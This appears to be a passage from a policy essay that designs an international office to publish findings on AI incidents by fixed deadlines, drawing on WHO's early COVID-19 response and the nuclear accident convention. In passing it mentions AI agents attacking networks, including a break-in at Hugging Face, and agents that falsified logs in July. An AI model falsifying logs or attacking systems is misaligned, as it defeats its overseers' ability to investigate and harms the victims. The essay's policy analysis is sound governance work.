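It worked much less well for facts that only China had. Chinese laboratories had decoded the virus's genome by about 2 January, but the authorities restricted publication. Zhang Yongzhen, a scientist in Shanghai, let a colleague in Australia post the genome on 11 January without official permission, and the authorities closed his laboratory the next day for "rectification". On 14 January WHO repeated the preliminary Chinese finding that there was no clear evidence of transmission between people. China confirmed such transmission on 20 January and closed off Wuhan on the 23rd. WHO declared an international emergency a week later.

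WHO publicly praised China throughout January 2020. Recordings obtained by the Associated Press later showed that WHO officials were complaining privately about how little China told them. They feared losing their limited access if they criticized China publicly. That fear was reasonable, but because of it WHO made little use of its power to act without the cooperation of a silent government. In 2021, an independent panel that reviewed the response recommended letting WHO publish information about outbreaks immediately, without any government's approval, and send investigators at short notice. Governments granted neither power when they amended the International Health Regulations in 2024.

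The two precedents suggest different things to copy and avoid:

| | Nuclear convention | Health regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the state | Immediately | 24 hours after assessment |
| Can outsiders start a case? | No | Yes, through WHO |
| If the state stays silent | Nothing | WHO may tell other governments |
| Military exemption | Weapons accidents | None |
| Penalty | None | None |

### A design that publishes by default

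WHO had to decide whether to annoy China while it needed China's help. A reporting system for AI could take that choice away from officials by fixing the publication date in advance. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a treaty sets up an incident office and a council like the one in the compute design, with 21 members and one vote each.

1. **Opening a file.** Victims, employees, researchers and governments can all report an incident. The office opens a file if two independent sources agree, or if one supplies technical evidence such as server records. It tells the state privately.
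2. **Answer.** The state acknowledges the file within one day and has ten days to explain what happened.
3. **Warning.** If other countries may be in danger, the office tells them immediately how to protect their systems, without naming the state.
4. **Draft.** On day 20 the office sends the council its finding, with the state's answer attached. If the state did not answer, the finding records that.
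5. **Publication.** The office publishes on day 30 unless 14 of the other 20 members vote against it. The accused cannot vote.

As with the compute penalty, the accused state needs 14 other members to side with it openly. Here they would be voting to suppress evidence about a danger that may affect their own citizens, and even the United States or China would find it hard to get those votes.

Unlike trade sanctions and chip embargoes, this system also does not require any government to carry out the decision at its own expense, because the office only has to publish a document. The penalty is therefore mild, and a state that does not mind bad publicity can ignore it. But other governments could use the finding to protect their networks, question the company or restrict its products at home.

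A 30-day deadline would have been far too long in Wuhan. Counted from WHO's request on 1 January, it would have put the finding on 31 January, a day after WHO declared an emergency. The warning in step 3 therefore matters more than the vote when an incident is still spreading. If a break-in has already ended, like the one at Hugging Face, a careful account can wait a month.

#### Secrecy claims

A state could say that publishing a finding would reveal military secrets or help hackers. The second worry is often justified, because publishing a weakness before it is repaired helps others exploit it. The treaty could let the state ask three independent experts to delay publishing technical details for a limited time, such as 90 days. It should not let the experts withhold the date, the type of incident, the countries affected or the state's failure to answer.

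A state's claim that a system is military is harder to handle. The United States and China would certainly refuse to report accidents involving their own weapons, and would probably insist on something like Article 3 of the nuclear convention. The treaty could allow this and still let the office open a file whenever an incident affected computers in another country. The office would work from the victim's evidence, so the state would not have to reveal secrets. The state could decline to answer, but the file would stay open even if it declared the system military.

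Some of these incidents would turn out to be espionage. The two countries hack each other's networks, and neither will want an international office to say so. The office could report only what an AI system did and where the attack came from, and leave governments to judge intent. Even those findings would often be disputed, especially if the agents had falsified logs, as they did in July.

#### False alarms

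An office that anyone can contact will receive many mistaken or malicious reports. Suppose it gets 200 reports a year, of which 20 describe real incidents. A loose test for opening files lets through 18 of the real reports and 18 of the 180 false ones. The strict test in step 1 lets through 14 real reports and 6 false ones. Suppose also that an honest answer from the accused state exposes five out of every six false reports, and that no state succeeds in lying about a real incident.

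| Test for opening a file | Real incidents missed | Wrong findings if states answer | Wrong findings if states stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 2 of 20 | 3 of 21 | 18 of 36 |
| Strict | 6 of 20 | 1 of 15 | 6 of 20 |

The strict test misses more incidents, but it is probably the better choice for a new office that cannot risk many mistakes about a powerful state. Innocent states also have a reason to answer, because most of the wrong findings in the table result from their silence. Some silent states will be innocent, so the office can say with certainty only that a state had ten days to answer and did not. It should not treat silence as proof that the incident happened.

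False findings could do damage in a crisis. War on the Rocks mentions a false AI-generated intelligence report that nearly led to war between the United States and China in the spring of 2026. The private first step helps because it gives each government a chance to explain before anyone accuses it publicly. The US–China channel would be a sensible place for that explanation.

#### Retaliation

Powerful states can punish countries that call for an investigation. In April 2020 Australia called for an independent inquiry into the origins of the coronavirus, and the next month China imposed duties of about 80% on Australian barley. China said the barley was underpriced, but it went on to restrict Australian wine, coal and other goods, and few observers thought the timing was a coincidence.

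Under the design, no government has to publicly request an inquiry. The office keeps its sources confidential and publishes in its own name, and a member that wants the finding released can abstain. This protects the members better than the office, since a powerful state could stop paying its contribution, refuse visas to the staff or press the host country to close the office. Long-term funding and offices in several countries would help. Employees who report their own company would need legal protection in their own country, which a foreign office cannot provide.

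Confidentiality would not protect a victim whose identity was obvious. If Hugging Face had been the only platform attacked, OpenAI and the US government would have known where the evidence came from. A smaller company that depended on OpenAI's models or on American investors might have preferred to say nothing.

#### Starting without the two powers

Neither the United States nor China is likely to join soon. Trump opposes any global regulation of AI. According to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), China told reporters in September that it wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. But it has not offered to let outsiders publish findings about Chinese companies.

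Other countries could start without the United States and China. They could require companies on their territory to report attacks by AI agents, then pool the evidence and publish what they found, even if the agents came from an American or Chinese laboratory. They would not need the consent of the state concerned to publish. The United States and China would have no duty to respond, and accidents that stayed inside their laboratories would remain hidden unless an employee spoke up. But a government that expected a finding to be published on a fixed date would often prefer to give its own account first.
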